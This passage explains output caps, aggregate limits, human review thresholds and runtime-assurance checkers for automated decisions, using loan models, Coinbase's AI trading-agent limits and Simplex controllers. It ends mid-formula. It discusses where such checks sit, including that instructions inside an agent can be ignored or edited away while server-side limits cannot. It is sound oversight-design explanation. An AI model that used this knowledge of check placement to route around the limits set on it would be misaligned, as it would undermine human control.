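# Hard Caps and Mandatory Human Review for High-Value Automated Decisions

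## What a cap on an automated decision is

Some lenders use a model, a program that scores how likely an applicant is to repay, and let it approve loans up to a fixed amount without a loan officer. Above that amount, a person decides or the loan does not go ahead. Similarly, trading firms limit the orders their software may send, hospitals limit the doses a pump will deliver, and makers of automated vehicles limit speed. Each of these limits is an output cap, a fixed upper limit on what an automated system may do without a person. It is meant to contain failures that nobody found in testing.

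In its survey of small business lending, the FDIC, the US deposit insurer, asks banks whose credit-scoring model approves loans automatically for the largest amount the model will approve. That amount is the cap, and at most American banks it is in effect zero. According to deBanked's *Only 10% of Banks Have a Credit-Scoring System* (2024), a trade-press summary of the results, only 3% of banks use a credit-scoring system to approve loans automatically, and less than 1% would approve $250,000 that way. The FDIC's *Loan Underwriting and Approval* (2024) gives the rationale for limiting by size, which is that a larger loan tends to get more scrutiny because the lender has more money at risk.

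Suppose a lender caps automatic approvals at $100,000. The figure alone doesn't specify, among other things, who can exceed it. Under a hard limit, the loan officer cannot release a larger automatic approval. Someone with authority may raise the cap for later applications, but nobody can raise it for the current one. A soft limit only produces a warning, which the officer may override, so two lenders can report the same $100,000 cap even if only one of them blocks larger automatic approvals.

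A review threshold is the size above which a person must approve a decision. In the simplest arrangement, it equals the cap. If both are $100,000, the model decides up to that amount and an officer decides above it. They can differ, as when a lender also requires a second signature on anything over $500,000, whether the model or an officer made the first decision.

A cap on each loan also doesn't limit the number of loans. If a faulty data feed made every applicant look creditworthy, the model might approve 2,000 loans of $40,000 in one morning. No loan would come near the cap, but the lender would have committed $80 million. An aggregate limit caps the total of many actions. A limit of $5 million a day would have stopped approvals after the 125th loan.

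### One application above the limit

A bakery might ask this lender for $140,000 to buy ovens. The model scores the bakery well, but the request is $40,000 over the cap. The outcome then depends on the fallback, which is the response the lender has programmed for requests that reach the cap.

Blocking the loan is the cheapest option to run. The bakery gets a refusal unrelated to its finances, and must apply elsewhere or ask for a smaller loan. The lender takes no risk and earns no interest. If it records the refusal as an ordinary one, it will later struggle to tell how much good business it lost because of the cap.

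The lender could instead cut the loan back to the limit and offer $100,000 at once, but that may be of little use if the ovens cost $140,000. The owner might borrow the rest elsewhere on worse terms, leaving the lender with a more indebted customer than the one it scored. Cutting back also limits an error without correcting it. If the bakery had asked for $14,000 and a form-reading program had added a zero, the lender would pay out $100,000 without anyone looking at the file. That is $86,000 more than the bakery asked for, instead of $126,000 more.

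Referral sends the file to a loan officer. The bakery keeps its chance of the full amount but waits longer for a decision, which can be a real loss. Funding Circle, an online lender to small businesses, reported for 2021 that 70% of its UK applications received instant decisions, some in as little as nine seconds. The lender pays for the officer's time, and the benefit depends on how many of the model's mistakes the officer catches. Referral also works only when the decision can wait. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) points out that a system that acts within milliseconds leaves no time for manual intervention, so it needs a mechanism that halts operations in some reasonable way instead.

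Stopping the whole system looks drastic for one oversized request, because the lender suspends all automatic approvals until someone finds out what happened, and every other applicant waits along with the bakery. Stopping everything makes more sense when reaching the limit is itself a sign of malfunction, as with the 125th loan of the morning. Industrial machinery often works this way. In an example from the ILO Encyclopaedia (2011), the International Labour Organization's handbook on workplace safety, a sensor detects that a machine is running too fast and a controller cuts the power to its motor.

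All of these arrangements measure the lender's losses. Varshney and Alemzadeh discuss a project that scored applications from poor households in rural India for loans to buy solar panels. They observe that the applicant wants approval regardless, the lender wants approval only where repayment is likely, and society has an interest in fairness between groups. A cap on approvals limits only the lender's exposure, so a model could wrongly reject a thousand sound bakeries without approaching the cap.

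### Intervals, confidence scores and speed limits

Some machine-learning writers unfortunately call an output cap a "prediction limit", a phrase statisticians already use for either end of a prediction interval. A prediction interval is a range that a model computes to contain the true value with a stated frequency, such as 95% of the time. For example, the model might predict that the bakery's sales next year will fall between $600,000 and $900,000. This range is an estimate, so it changes with the data and reflects the model's mistakes. The cap is a limit the lender sets on its own conduct, and it stays at $100,000 however wide the interval is.

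A model's confidence score is easy to confuse with a cap because designers also use it as a safeguard. Under the "reject option", a model gives no prediction when its confidence is low, and a person decides instead. Varshney and Alemzadeh explain that this goes wrong where training data were scarce. A model that sorts cases into two classes draws a boundary between them, and the usual method treats a case far from the boundary as a confident one. That is reasonable where the training data were plentiful, but where there were few or none, the boundary's position reflects assumptions built into the model, and distance from it means very little. In one of their own projects, which predicted which IBM employees would resign, an employee in Australia had gone 17 years without a promotion, and nobody else in the data was similar. They recommend that a person examine rare cases like this every time,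 whatever the score.

A cap on the amount still applies when the model is wrong but highly confident. It is cruder than a confidence threshold, though, because it sends the officer many large loans that the model judged correctly and lets small loans through without review even when the model was close to guessing. A lender can use both, and SE-ML's *Apply Layered Guardrails to ML System Behaviour*, an entry in a catalogue of engineering practices, recommends checking that outputs fall within an expected range and routing low-confidence ones to a fallback or a person.

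A legal speed limit depends on the driver's choice to obey it, since a driver can exceed it and may be fined. A speed cap in an automated vehicle removes that choice because the controller will not command a higher speed. A fixed cap also differs from software that reads road signs and keeps to the posted limit. That software can apply the wrong limit if it misreads a sign, while a fixed cap holds regardless of what the cameras detect.

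### Action limits in machine-learning practice

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, was an early and influential statement of the practice. It describes the maintenance problems that build up after a firm puts a learning system into service. Sculley and colleagues argued that testing before release is not enough when the outside world keeps changing, so engineers must also monitor the live system and know what to monitor. They suggested setting "action limits" on systems that take actions such as bidding on items or marking messages as spam. These limits should be "broad enough not to trigger spuriously", and a system that reaches one should send an automatic alert and prompt manual intervention or investigation. The advice takes up three sentences and rests on the judgment of experienced engineers, with no data to support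 it.

An action limit in this sense is reached far less often than the lender's cap. Sound businesses often ask for more than $100,000, so the lender's cap divides ordinary work between the model and the officers, and an application above it doesn't suggest that anything is wrong. Sculley and colleagues meant a limit that a healthy system almost never reaches, so that each hit is evidence of a fault. The same line of code could serve either purpose but would have trouble serving both, because people soon stop investigating an alarm that goes off fifty times a day.

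Sculley and colleagues also noted that engineers often set decision thresholds by hand, and that a threshold that suited the old model may be invalid once the model updates on new data. A dollar cap is less vulnerable to this than a cutoff on a model's score, because $100,000 of exposure means the same thing before and after retraining. Sculley and colleagues warned too that relying on people to answer alerts can be brittle when time is short, and thought automated responses were often well worth the investment. That warning applies to their own recipe for action limits, which includes manual investigation.

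Later writers extended the idea from limits on amounts to rules of any kind. *Why you should care about debugging machine learning models* (Hall and Burt, 2019) describes "model assertions", business rules that act on a model's predictions and can override them in real time, such as a check on a customer's age when a model recommends showing that customer advertisements for alcohol. *Model Assertions as a Tool for Quality Assurance and Improving ML Models* (Stanford DAWN, 2019) gives returning control to a human operator as one possible response to a violation, which amounts to the referral fallback. SE-ML adds that the mechanism should be separate from the model, and that engineers should look for the root cause of every violation in production. Kaestner and Vasilescu's Carnegie Mellon University course, *Machine Learning in Production* (2025), teaches students to treat a model as an unreliable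 component.

### What kind of safeguard a cap is

Varshney and Alemzadeh, drawing on safety engineering, define safety as the reduction of both risk and epistemic uncertainty where outcomes are bad enough to count as harm. Risk is the expected harm, which one can calculate when the probabilities are known. Epistemic uncertainty is lack of knowledge, including ignorance of the probabilities. A cap is attractive under this definition because it limits the loss even when the probabilities are unknown. However likely the model is to have misjudged a borrower, the lender cannot lose more principal on an automatic loan than the $100,000 it lent.

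*Principles of engineering safety* (Möller and Hansson, 2008) sorts 24 principles from the engineering literature into four categories. Varshney and Alemzadeh drew on these categories for their methods and gave each one a machine-learning counterpart.

| Strategy | In engineering | In machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Inherently safe design | An airship with no hydrogen in it | Models that people can interpret; inputs that have a causal link to the outcome |
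| Safety reserves | A structure that can bear more than its design load | A model chosen to perform tolerably in the worst of several uncertain conditions |
| Safe fail | A fuse, a boiler's safety valve, a dead man's switch on a train | The reject option |
| Procedural safeguards | Audits, training, posted warnings | Interfaces that guide and warn operators; open code and data |

The reserve in the second row can be written mathematically. Let θ be whatever is unknown about the conditions of use, R(h, θ) the expected loss of a model h under those conditions, and R*(θ) the loss of the best possible model if θ were known. The designer picks an h that keeps the largest value of either the ratio R(h, θ)/R*(θ) or the difference R(h, θ) − R*(θ) small.

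A cap is mainly a safe-fail measure. When a request exceeds the range in which the lender trusts the model, automatic approval stops and the lender is exposed to no further loss, much as a fuse breaks a circuit. The cap can also include a safety reserve. A lender that could absorb a $200,000 loss on one loan but sets the cap at $100,000 has a safety factor of two. A soft limit, which only triggers a warning, is closer to a procedural safeguard.

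One could also argue that a hard limit is inherently safe design, since under it the large unreviewed loan should never occur, but that depends on how the lender enforces the limit. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare distinguish passive safeguards, which keep a system safe by their presence, from active ones, which are less reliable because they must detect a condition and correct it. A line of code that compares each loan with $100,000 is active, while funding all of the model's loans from an account that holds only $5 million is closer to passive. Active protection can be unavailable when it is needed, and the ILO Encyclopaedia describes even a self-checking protection system as having only a certain probability of being available on demand.

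### The two claims behind a cap

A lender that caps the amount its model can approve, and has an officer review anything larger, relies on two claims. The first is that the cap limits the harm from errors that testing missed. Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, argues for such barriers with the example of a builder who presents a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. The risk analysis puts the probability of sinking extremely low, and a cost-benefit study finds that lifeboats would cost more than a billion dollars per life saved. Hansson would keep the lifeboats because the calculations may be wrong, with disastrous results. US bank supervisors take a similar view of models. In guidance quoted in O'Reilly's *Contemporary Machine Learning Risk Management*, they concede that model risk "cannot be eliminated" even with skilled modelling and robust validation.

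This is a good reason to have some barrier, but a weak guide to which one to choose or how much to spend on it. Taken alone, it would also justify a backup for every barrier. Whether caps in particular work is a factual question. Tests have trouble ruling out rare large errors, but the errors they miss may instead be small and numerous, like the 2,000 loans of $40,000. The cap must also keep working when the system around it fails. If a corrupted record shows a $900,000 loan as $90,000, the model and the cap both use the wrong number. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables both the system and its safeguard.

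The second claim is that human review above the cap improves decisions. The O'Reilly chapter recommends the most human review for the systems with the highest "materiality", the probability of a harm multiplied by the likely loss. Its example is Zillow, a property company that began buying homes in 2018 using its pricing algorithm. At first, local agents priced each home and a team of experts vetted every offer. Zillow then phased out the experts to make offers faster, and in November 2021 it wrote down its stock of homes by more than $500 million. The chapter calls the loss of human review "probably a factor". The case doesn't seem to support a stronger conclusion, since a pandemic and a shortage of contractors hit the business in the same period, and nobody can say which purchases the experts would have refused.

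Officers who review a model's decisions are useful only if they correct wrong decisions more often than they reverse right ones. People tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, which psychologists call automation bias. An officer who signs whatever the model recommends corrects no errors and also fails to contain the model. A lender that blocks every loan over $100,000 contains its model even if its officers are useless, whereas one that refers those loans to officers contains it only as far as they are willing to refuse them.

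## Why testing alone cannot exclude rare large errors

Before release, a lender might run its loan model on 300,000 past applications, check every decision, and find no serious error. A model that occasionally makes serious errors could still produce that record. Suppose the model makes a serious error on a fraction p of applications, and the applications are independent. The chance of n clean results is then (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually treat a result as implausible if its chance is below 5%, so the largest plausible p solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For large n, this p is about 3/n, an approximation known as the rule of three.

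If a model makes no serious errors in 300,000 test cases, the 95% upper bound on its serious error rate is 1 in 100,000. A lender that uses the model to decide a million applications a year could therefore still make 10 serious errors a year. The true number may be zero, but the lender would need 3 million test cases without a serious error to bring the bound down to one error a year.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar answer by a different method. They considered an observer who knows nothing about a program's failure rate except that the program has run for time t₀ without failing. For this observer, the probability that it runs for another time t without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%. By the same formula, a lender that has made 300,000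 loan decisions without a serious error has only a 23% chance of making the next year's million decisions without one.

An observer with good reasons to trust the program beforehand would be more optimistic, but those reasons need evidence too. A lender might cite the success of its last eight models. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, the chance of another success after n successes in n attempts is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 90% here. That leaves a one in ten chance that the ninth model is bad, and the formula assumes that the ninth model resembles the other eight.

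### Aircraft software and driverless cars

Engineers first met this problem in systems where a failure can kill people. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) considers a flight system whose probability of failure on a ten-hour flight must be at most one in a billion. A system that just meets this requirement fails about once every 10 billion hours. Testing one copy would take 1.14 million years, on average, to produce a single failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years. Such a strict requirement is reasonable for a large fleet. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that even at one failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

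Fixing each fault as it appears improves reliability less and less, probably because testing finds the frequent faults first. In test data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed from a military-style command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the estimated time between failures grew less than fourfold. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, even IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics that recommends statistical testing, includes the caveat that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

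Loan models are easier to test than flight controls in one respect. Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs and can be tested much faster than real time. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait falls from 1.14 million years to 1.3 years. At that speed, the lender could run its 300,000 applications overnight. But they add that someone must also determine whether each answer was correct, which often takes longer than running the program. A loan may take years to go bad, and the lender never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini argue that, for testing in general, cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible and the main doubt is now about the simulation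 and the method of judging the answers.

Kalra and Paddock (2016) made the best-known version of this argument in *Driving to Safety*, a report on driverless cars for the RAND research institute. They started from the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a developer would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. That would take a fleet of 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. This is the rule of three again, since 3 divided by 275 million is about 1.09 per 100 million. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the developer would have to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles. Crashes and injuries are far more common than deaths, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show that driverless cars do no worse on those measures.

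*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such estimates rely on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes, and proposes a method for zero to ten fatal crashes. The objection doesn't apply to Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million miles, which they derived from the binomial distribution. It also matters little for their figure of 8.8 billion miles, which corresponds to 96 deaths, well above the 30 they treat as the minimum for using the normal approximation.

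Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has covered about the distance that Kalra and Paddock called for, though mostly while carrying passengers rather than in tests before release. By its own figures, Waymo had driven more than 270 million driverless miles by June 2026, with 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than it would expect from human drivers. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (2026) reports that researchers at an American insurers' institute studied 50 million of the company's earlier miles and found 81% fewer injury crashes.

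Waymo's cars may well be much safer than human drivers when it comes to deaths too, but mileage alone can't yet show it. Clubic notes that Waymo still has too few miles to analyse fatal crashes separately. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, an Arizona news report, describes a motorcyclist who ran into the back of a Waymo car in September 2025, fell, and died after another car struck them. Waymo's car may have done nothing wrong, but the human death rate also counts deaths regardless of fault. The report found no other death in federal crash data for June 2025 to May 2026, but that period covers only part of Waymo's mileage, so there may be others. Even a single death raises the 95% upper bound on the death rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of miles driven. Over 271 million miles that is 1.75 deaths per 100 million, which is above the human rate. Waymo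 would need at least 435 million miles to get below it, and any further death would raise the bound again.

### When the conditions change

All of these bounds assume that future cases resemble the tests. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability can only be stated for a particular environment, and that when they wrote, nobody knew how to convert a figure from one environment to another. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* (2026) points out that Waymo's comparison leaves out motorways and covers cities where it practically never snows. For driving in snow, n is close to zero, so the rule of three gives no useful bound.

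A lender's test data can have the same gap without anyone noticing. If all 300,000 applications date from years of low unemployment, the lender has tested its model under only one set of economic conditions. The results are also not independent, because a recession would hit thousands of those borrowers at once. Statisticians can sometimes correct for a known difference between the test data and the real world, but Varshney and Alemzadeh note that this is impossible when nobody knows which population the data came from.

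Updates also weaken the evidence from testing. Littlewood and Strigini observe that an attempted repair may introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse it could be. They see no way to gain confidence in a repair except to run the program for a long time afterwards without a failure. Retraining a model changes much more than a typical repair. A lender with a million applications a year that retrains every quarter gets at most about 250,000 decisions from each version.

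Butler and Finelli concluded that engineers must either accept a less demanding requirement or give up on proving reliability by experiment, and they found neither option appealing. Littlewood and Strigini reject a single numerical limit for all systems, since the testing needed depends on the claim and the desired level of confidence. A cap can make the claim easier to support. Suppose the lender makes N decisions a year, can tolerate a total loss of B, and caps the loss on any one decision at c. It can then tolerate B/c errors a year, and by the rule of three it needs about 3·N·c/B clean tests to show that it will stay within that number. With a million decisions, a tolerable loss of $1 million and a cap of $100,000, it needs 300,000 tests, which is feasible. If a single error could cost $10 million, it would need 30 million. The calculation still assumes stable conditions, but the cap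 limits each loss even when conditions change.

### What a cap does to the average loss

How much a cap reduces losses depends on how the sizes of errors are distributed. In a heavy-tailed distribution, very large values are rare but big enough to account for much of the total. The standard example is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a loss exceeds x is (m/x)^a, where m is the smallest possible loss and a smaller exponent a means a heavier tail. When a is greater than 1, the mean loss is am/(a − 1).

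Now suppose the lender cuts every loss back to a cap c. The new mean is m plus the area under the curve (m/x)^a between m and c, which works out as:

m + m/(a − 1) · (1 − (m/c)^(a − 1))

If the minimum loss is $10,000 and the exponent is 1.1, a cap of $100,000 reduces the mean loss per error from $110,000 to about $30,600, although it affects only about 7.9% of errors. The exponent is an illustrative assumption, so it is worth testing other values.

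| Exponent | Mean loss without a cap | Mean loss with a $100,000 cap | Share of errors affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | $210,000 | $31,700 | 8.9% |
| 1.1 | $110,000 | $30,600 | 7.9% |
| 1.2 | $60,000 | $28,500 | 6.3% |
| 3 | $15,000 | $14,950 | 0.1% |

With an exponent of 3, large errors are so rare that the cap saves almost nothing. When the tail is heavy, a small change in the exponent changes the mean loss by more than a factor of three without a cap, but hardly at all with one. This matters because a lender would struggle to estimate the exponent from tests. With an exponent of 1.1, half of the expected loss comes from errors above $10 million, but only about 1 error in 2,000 is that large. A test that found 100 errors would have a 95% chance of finding none above $10 million. Few small-business lenders could make an error of that size, but a trading firm might.

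The result also depends on what the lender does with loans above the cap. The table assumes that the lender cuts the loan back to the cap and loses the whole capped amount. If it instead blocks every loan above $100,000, the mean loss falls further, to about $22,600. If it refers those loans to officers who catch half of the errors, the mean loss is about $66,300. If the officers catch only a tenth, the mean loss is about $101,300, not much below the $110,000 expected without a cap. Blocking loans and cutting them back also have costs, because most of the affected loans are sound.

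### When a review pays for itself

A lender that refers large loans has to decide where large begins. Let k be the cost of one review, p the probability that the model's decision is wrong, q the catch rate (the share of errors that the reviewer detects and corrects) and s the share of the loan's value that the lender loses if an error goes through. Reviewing a loan of value v saves p·q·s·v on average. This equals the cost of the review when

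v* = k/(p·q·s)

Above v*, the average review saves more than it costs. If a review costs $200, the model is wrong 0.5% of the time, the officer catches half of the errors and an error costs 60% of the loan, v* is about $133,000. If the officer catches only 10% of the errors, v* rises to about $667,000. The review threshold therefore depends heavily on how well people check a machine's work, which experimenters have measured.

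The formula leaves out the harm that reviewers do. Suppose the officer also wrongly refuses 1% of sound loans, and the lender would have earned 3% of the value on each. With a 50% catch rate, the break-even value rises from $133,000 to about $166,000. With a 10% catch rate, it rises to about $133 million, and the lender would do better to skip the review because the officer's mistakes cancel almost all of the savings.

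Under the rule of three, a lender that trusted its clean test would set p in the same formula at no more than 1 in 100,000. The break-even value would then be at least $67 million, so the lender would review almost nothing. The errors that a clean test fails to exclude therefore don't justify routine review by themselves. Reviewing loans of $133,000 is justified only if the model is known to be wrong fairly often, or if the lender suspects that conditions have changed and the test result no longer holds.

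Blocking needs a different justification. When the lender blocks a loan, it gives up a 3% profit if the loan was sound and avoids a 60% loss if it was not. Blocking therefore saves money on average only if the model is wrong at least about 5% of the time, whether the loan is for $10,000 or $1 million. Size matters if harm grows faster than the amount lent. For example, a lender might survive a hundred losses of $100,000 over several years but go bankrupt after one loss of $10 million. Size also matters if the model is less reliable on large loans, which is plausible because its training data usually includes fewer of them.

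### The cap must not fail along with the model

These calculations assume that the cap works whenever the model fails. The chance that a large error gets through is the chance that the model makes one, multiplied by the chance that the cap fails given that the model has erred. If the failures are independent, the second number is the cap's ordinary failure rate. Suppose the model makes a large error once in 100,000 decisions and the cap fails once in 10,000. Then one large error gets through in a billion decisions. But if 1% of the model's large errors come from a corrupted loan amount that the cap also reads, the figure is about one in 10 million, a hundred times worse. This is a common-cause failure, and improving the cap's code would not prevent it.

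Software engineers once hoped to get very high reliability by having separate teams write several versions of a program and letting the versions vote. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so programs written by separate teams tend to fail on the same ones. They add that multiple versions still improve reliability, but by much less than they would if failures were independent.

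A cap has an advantage over a second loan model. An applicant with unusual accounts may be hard for any model to judge, but comparing $140,000 with a $100,000 cap is no harder for that applicant than for any other. The cap's code can also be short enough for engineers to argue that it contains no faults. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) suggest that this kind of evidence is useful for pairs of unlike systems. But even a fault-free cap fails if the amount is wrong or if someone's update removes the check.

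Testing is also a poor way to establish independence. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, a single version fails about once in 100,000 hours and two versions fail together once in 10 million hours. Engineers could run the system for 100 years, most likely see no joint failure, and conclude that the versions were independent and the system hundreds of times more reliable than it was. Butler and Finelli consider independence a reasonable assumption for hardware components that have separate housings and power supplies and are electrically isolated. The argument for a cap's independence similarly has to be based on how engineers build it.

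Even a cap that never fails does not catch errors below its limit. If a model underpriced 200,000 loans by $500 each, the lender would lose $100 million without any loan or daily total looking unusual. A cap also does not prevent wrongful refusals, and it adds to them when it blocks valid decisions.

### Referring uncertain cases instead of large ones

An alternative is to refer the cases that the model is unsure about. The engineer C. K. Chow worked out the standard rule for this approach, which is called the reject option. In the rule's simplest form, the model refers a case when its estimated probability of error, multiplied by the cost of an error, exceeds the cost of referral.

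Chow's rule can be combined with the break-even formula by replacing the average error rate p with p(x), the model's estimate of the chance of error on application x. The lender should then refer a loan when p(x)·v is greater than k/(q·s), which is about $667 with the figures above. For a $40,000 loan with a 5% chance of error, p(x)·v is $2,000, so the loan goes to an officer. For a $400,000 loan with a 0.1% chance, it is $400, so the model decides. If the estimates are accurate, this uses the officers' time better than a rule based on size alone, which would refer only the second loan.

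p(x) comes from the same model whose errors the lender is worried about. Suppose an applicant for $900,000 has forged accounts of a kind the model has never seen. The accounts appear to show an excellent business, so the model estimates the chance of error at 0.01%. That gives an expected loss of $90, and the loan is approved without review. A cap of $100,000 would have sent it to an officer, however good the applicant looked. The officer might also have missed the forgery, but would have had a chance to find it.

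Researchers have tried to improve on a simple confidence cutoff through "learning to defer", in which developers train a system to choose between deciding and handing the case to a person, taking account of the mistakes that the person tends to make. This can help when the model and the reviewer have different weaknesses. In a related approach, Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering*, trained a language model to answer yes, no or "TBD", meaning that the evidence is insufficient. Because the training data included examples labelled TBD, the model could learn what an unclear case looks like. The operator can also set confidence thresholds and change them without retraining the model.

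Chandrasekaran's model chose the correct answer (yes, no or TBD) in 82.6% of 44,597 test cases. It did worst on TBD, scoring 0.80 on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, compared with 0.83 for yes and 0.85 for no. On a separate validation set, its stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points on average. These results come from one company's preprint and use test data prepared for the same task. They don't show how the model would handle a kind of case nobody had thought to label, such as the forged accounts.

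An average gap of a few points is also weak evidence about the very confident decisions, which are the ones that escape review. To confirm that decisions scored at 99.999% confidence are wrong no more than once in 100,000 times, the lender would need about 300,000 such decisions with known outcomes and no errors. It probably has far fewer among its largest loans.

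## How caps are designed and where they are placed

A lender that decides to cap its loan model, for example at $100,000, still has most of the design to do. Its engineers must decide what to measure, where to compare it with the limit, how to set the limit, what happens above it and who may change it. They also need a way to check whether the cap works.

### Choosing the quantity

Coinbase, a US cryptocurrency exchange, lets customers connect AI agents to their trading accounts. An agent is a program built on a language model that carries out tasks, such as placing trades, by itself. When Coinbase launched the service in June 2026, it promised that customers would "soon" be able to set a maximum trade size. Coinbase has since added three limits, according to The Paypers, a payments trade publication. The first caps the size of each trade, for instance at $100. The second caps the total that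 the agent can trade in 24 hours. The third, auto-stop, halts trading once a portfolio has lost more than a set percentage, such as 5%.

Each limit covers a gap in the others. A 24-hour limit of $1,000 would stop an agent stuck in a loop after ten trades of $100. An agent could stay within that limit and still lose money on most of its trades for weeks, in which case only auto-stop would halt it. But auto-stop acts only after losses have occurred, so a sudden fall in prices can take the loss well past 5% before trading halts. As The Paypers describes it, auto-stop also only prevents new trades, so whatever the agent has already bought can keep losing value.

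Coinbase says the 24-hour limit is rolling, so each check adds up all orders from the last 24 hours. A limit that reset at midnight would let the agent trade $1,000 at 11:59 p.m. and another $1,000 two minutes later. The rolling limit prevents this, but it still allows $7,000 in a week.

Engineers who control machines often also limit how fast a quantity may change. If a model sets a lender's interest rates and may move them by at most 0.1 percentage points a day, a fault would take 20 days to push rates two points too low, and someone will probably notice before then. If harm begins at a distance D from the normal value and the quantity can change by r per day, people have D/r days to react. A limit on speed alone only delays the full effect of a fault, and it delays justified changes too. If market rates fell by half a point, the model would take five days to follow.

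The measurement may also be an estimate of what the designer wants to limit. Coinbase values an order when the agent submits it and leaves out fees. A market order executes at whatever price is available, so it can cost more than the cap. To cap a purchase exactly, the agent has to specify how many dollars to spend instead of how many units to buy.

### A simple checker around a complex controller

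A cap is weakest when it is placed in the instructions a person gives the model. A customer might tell an agent to spend no more than $20 on market research, but Coinbase warns that its servers don't enforce such an instruction. A check in the agent's own program is stronger, though anyone who can edit the program can remove it. Coinbase runs its trading limits on its own servers and checks every new or edited order against them, so the limits apply even when the agent makes a mistake.

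Control engineers have a well-developed version of this arrangement. In the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s, a complex controller runs the system as long as a simpler one could still take over safely. The complex controller performs better, but engineers can fully verify only the simple one. A small decision module monitors the system and switches to the simple controller when necessary. With this design, engineers need to verify only the module and the simple controller, and they can replace the complex one without starting again. In a related design called "doer/checker", one component proposes each action and another accepts or rejects it. Aviation engineers usually call this family of designs runtime assurance.

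The difficult part is deciding when to switch. Suppose a robot cart is heading for a wall at speed v, and its brakes can slow it at a rate b. It needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop. If the module waits until the cart is exactly that far from the wall, it may be too late, because the cart keeps moving until the next check. With a check every T seconds and a cart that can accelerate at up to a, the module should leave the complex controller in charge only if the distance to the wall is at least

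vT + ½aT² + (v + aT)²/(2b)

The first two terms are the furthest the cart can travel before the next check, and the last is the distance it then needs to stop. At a speed of 5 metres per second, with braking of 2.5 metres per second squared and acceleration of 1, a module that checks ten times a second must take over about 5.7 metres from the wall, and one that checks once a second must take over at 12.7 metres. A person who checked every ten seconds would have to take over at 145 metres, so in most buildings the complex controller would never run.

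A lender's cap is a simpler case of the same design. The lender can refuse a loan at any moment, so the check only has to compare the amount with the cap, without accounting for a stopping distance. In both cases, however, the design protects only against faults in the complex part. If the cart's controller and module share a sensor that overstates the distance to the wall, both will be wrong. The module therefore needs its own sensor, just as a loan cap needs an independent record of the amount.

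### How many systems have such a check

*Machine Learning in the Wild* (Arshid, Bifolco and colleagues, 2026) examines 173 open-source Python projects that use a popular library of machine-learning models. The researchers searched GitHub, a site where developers share code, for projects in areas such as health care, finance and driving, which they matched to the EU AI Act's descriptions of high-risk systems. They read the code by hand and found that the model's output drove a decision in 45 projects, and that no person took part in 36 of those. One driving project sends a model's throttle and brake commands to the vehicle without human approval.

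Of the 45 projects, 40 process the model's output before using it and 5 use it raw. Most of the processing is unrelated to caps.

| Type of processing | Times found | What it does | Includes output caps? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output structuring | 13 | Puts the model's text into a format that the program can read | No |
| Output consistency | 11 | Applies experts' rules, such as a limit on acceleration or on investment in one stock | Some |
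| Auto-refiner | 9 | Evaluates the output and runs the model again | No |
| Multi-agent coordination | 9 | Has several models agree on an answer | No |
| Confidence threshold | 7 | Acts only when the model's confidence is high enough | No |

Arshid and colleagues don't count caps separately. Caps can make up at most the 11 cases of output consistency, about a quarter of the projects, and the real number is probably lower because that group also includes rules such as not prescribing two incompatible drugs together. The projects are all public and built on one library, and Arshid and colleagues caution that commercial software may differ. A bank's internal systems could have far more caps, or better ones.

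### Setting the number

The largest loss a lender could absorb sets an upper limit on the cap. Its ordinary business sets a lower limit, since a cap that stops too many sound loans makes the model pointless. If a lender receives a million applications a year, or about 4,000 each working day, a cap that 1% of requests exceed sends 40 files a day to loan officers, and a cap that 0.1% exceed sends four. If the lender can't absorb a loss as large as either of those caps, no cap will meet both limits, and it must hire more officers or refuse more business.

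A fixed dollar cap also becomes stricter over time because of inflation. At 3% inflation a year, a $100,000 cap is worth about $74,000 in today's money after ten years, so it stops more and more ordinary loans. That is a good reason to raise the cap, but whoever raises it could raise it too far.

Some limits should depend on the circumstances from the start. A speed of 70 kilometres per hour is safe on an empty road and dangerous two metres behind a lorry. In 2017, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, a set of rules that computes limits from the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles. For a car that follows another in the same lane, the minimum gap is

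d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2h)

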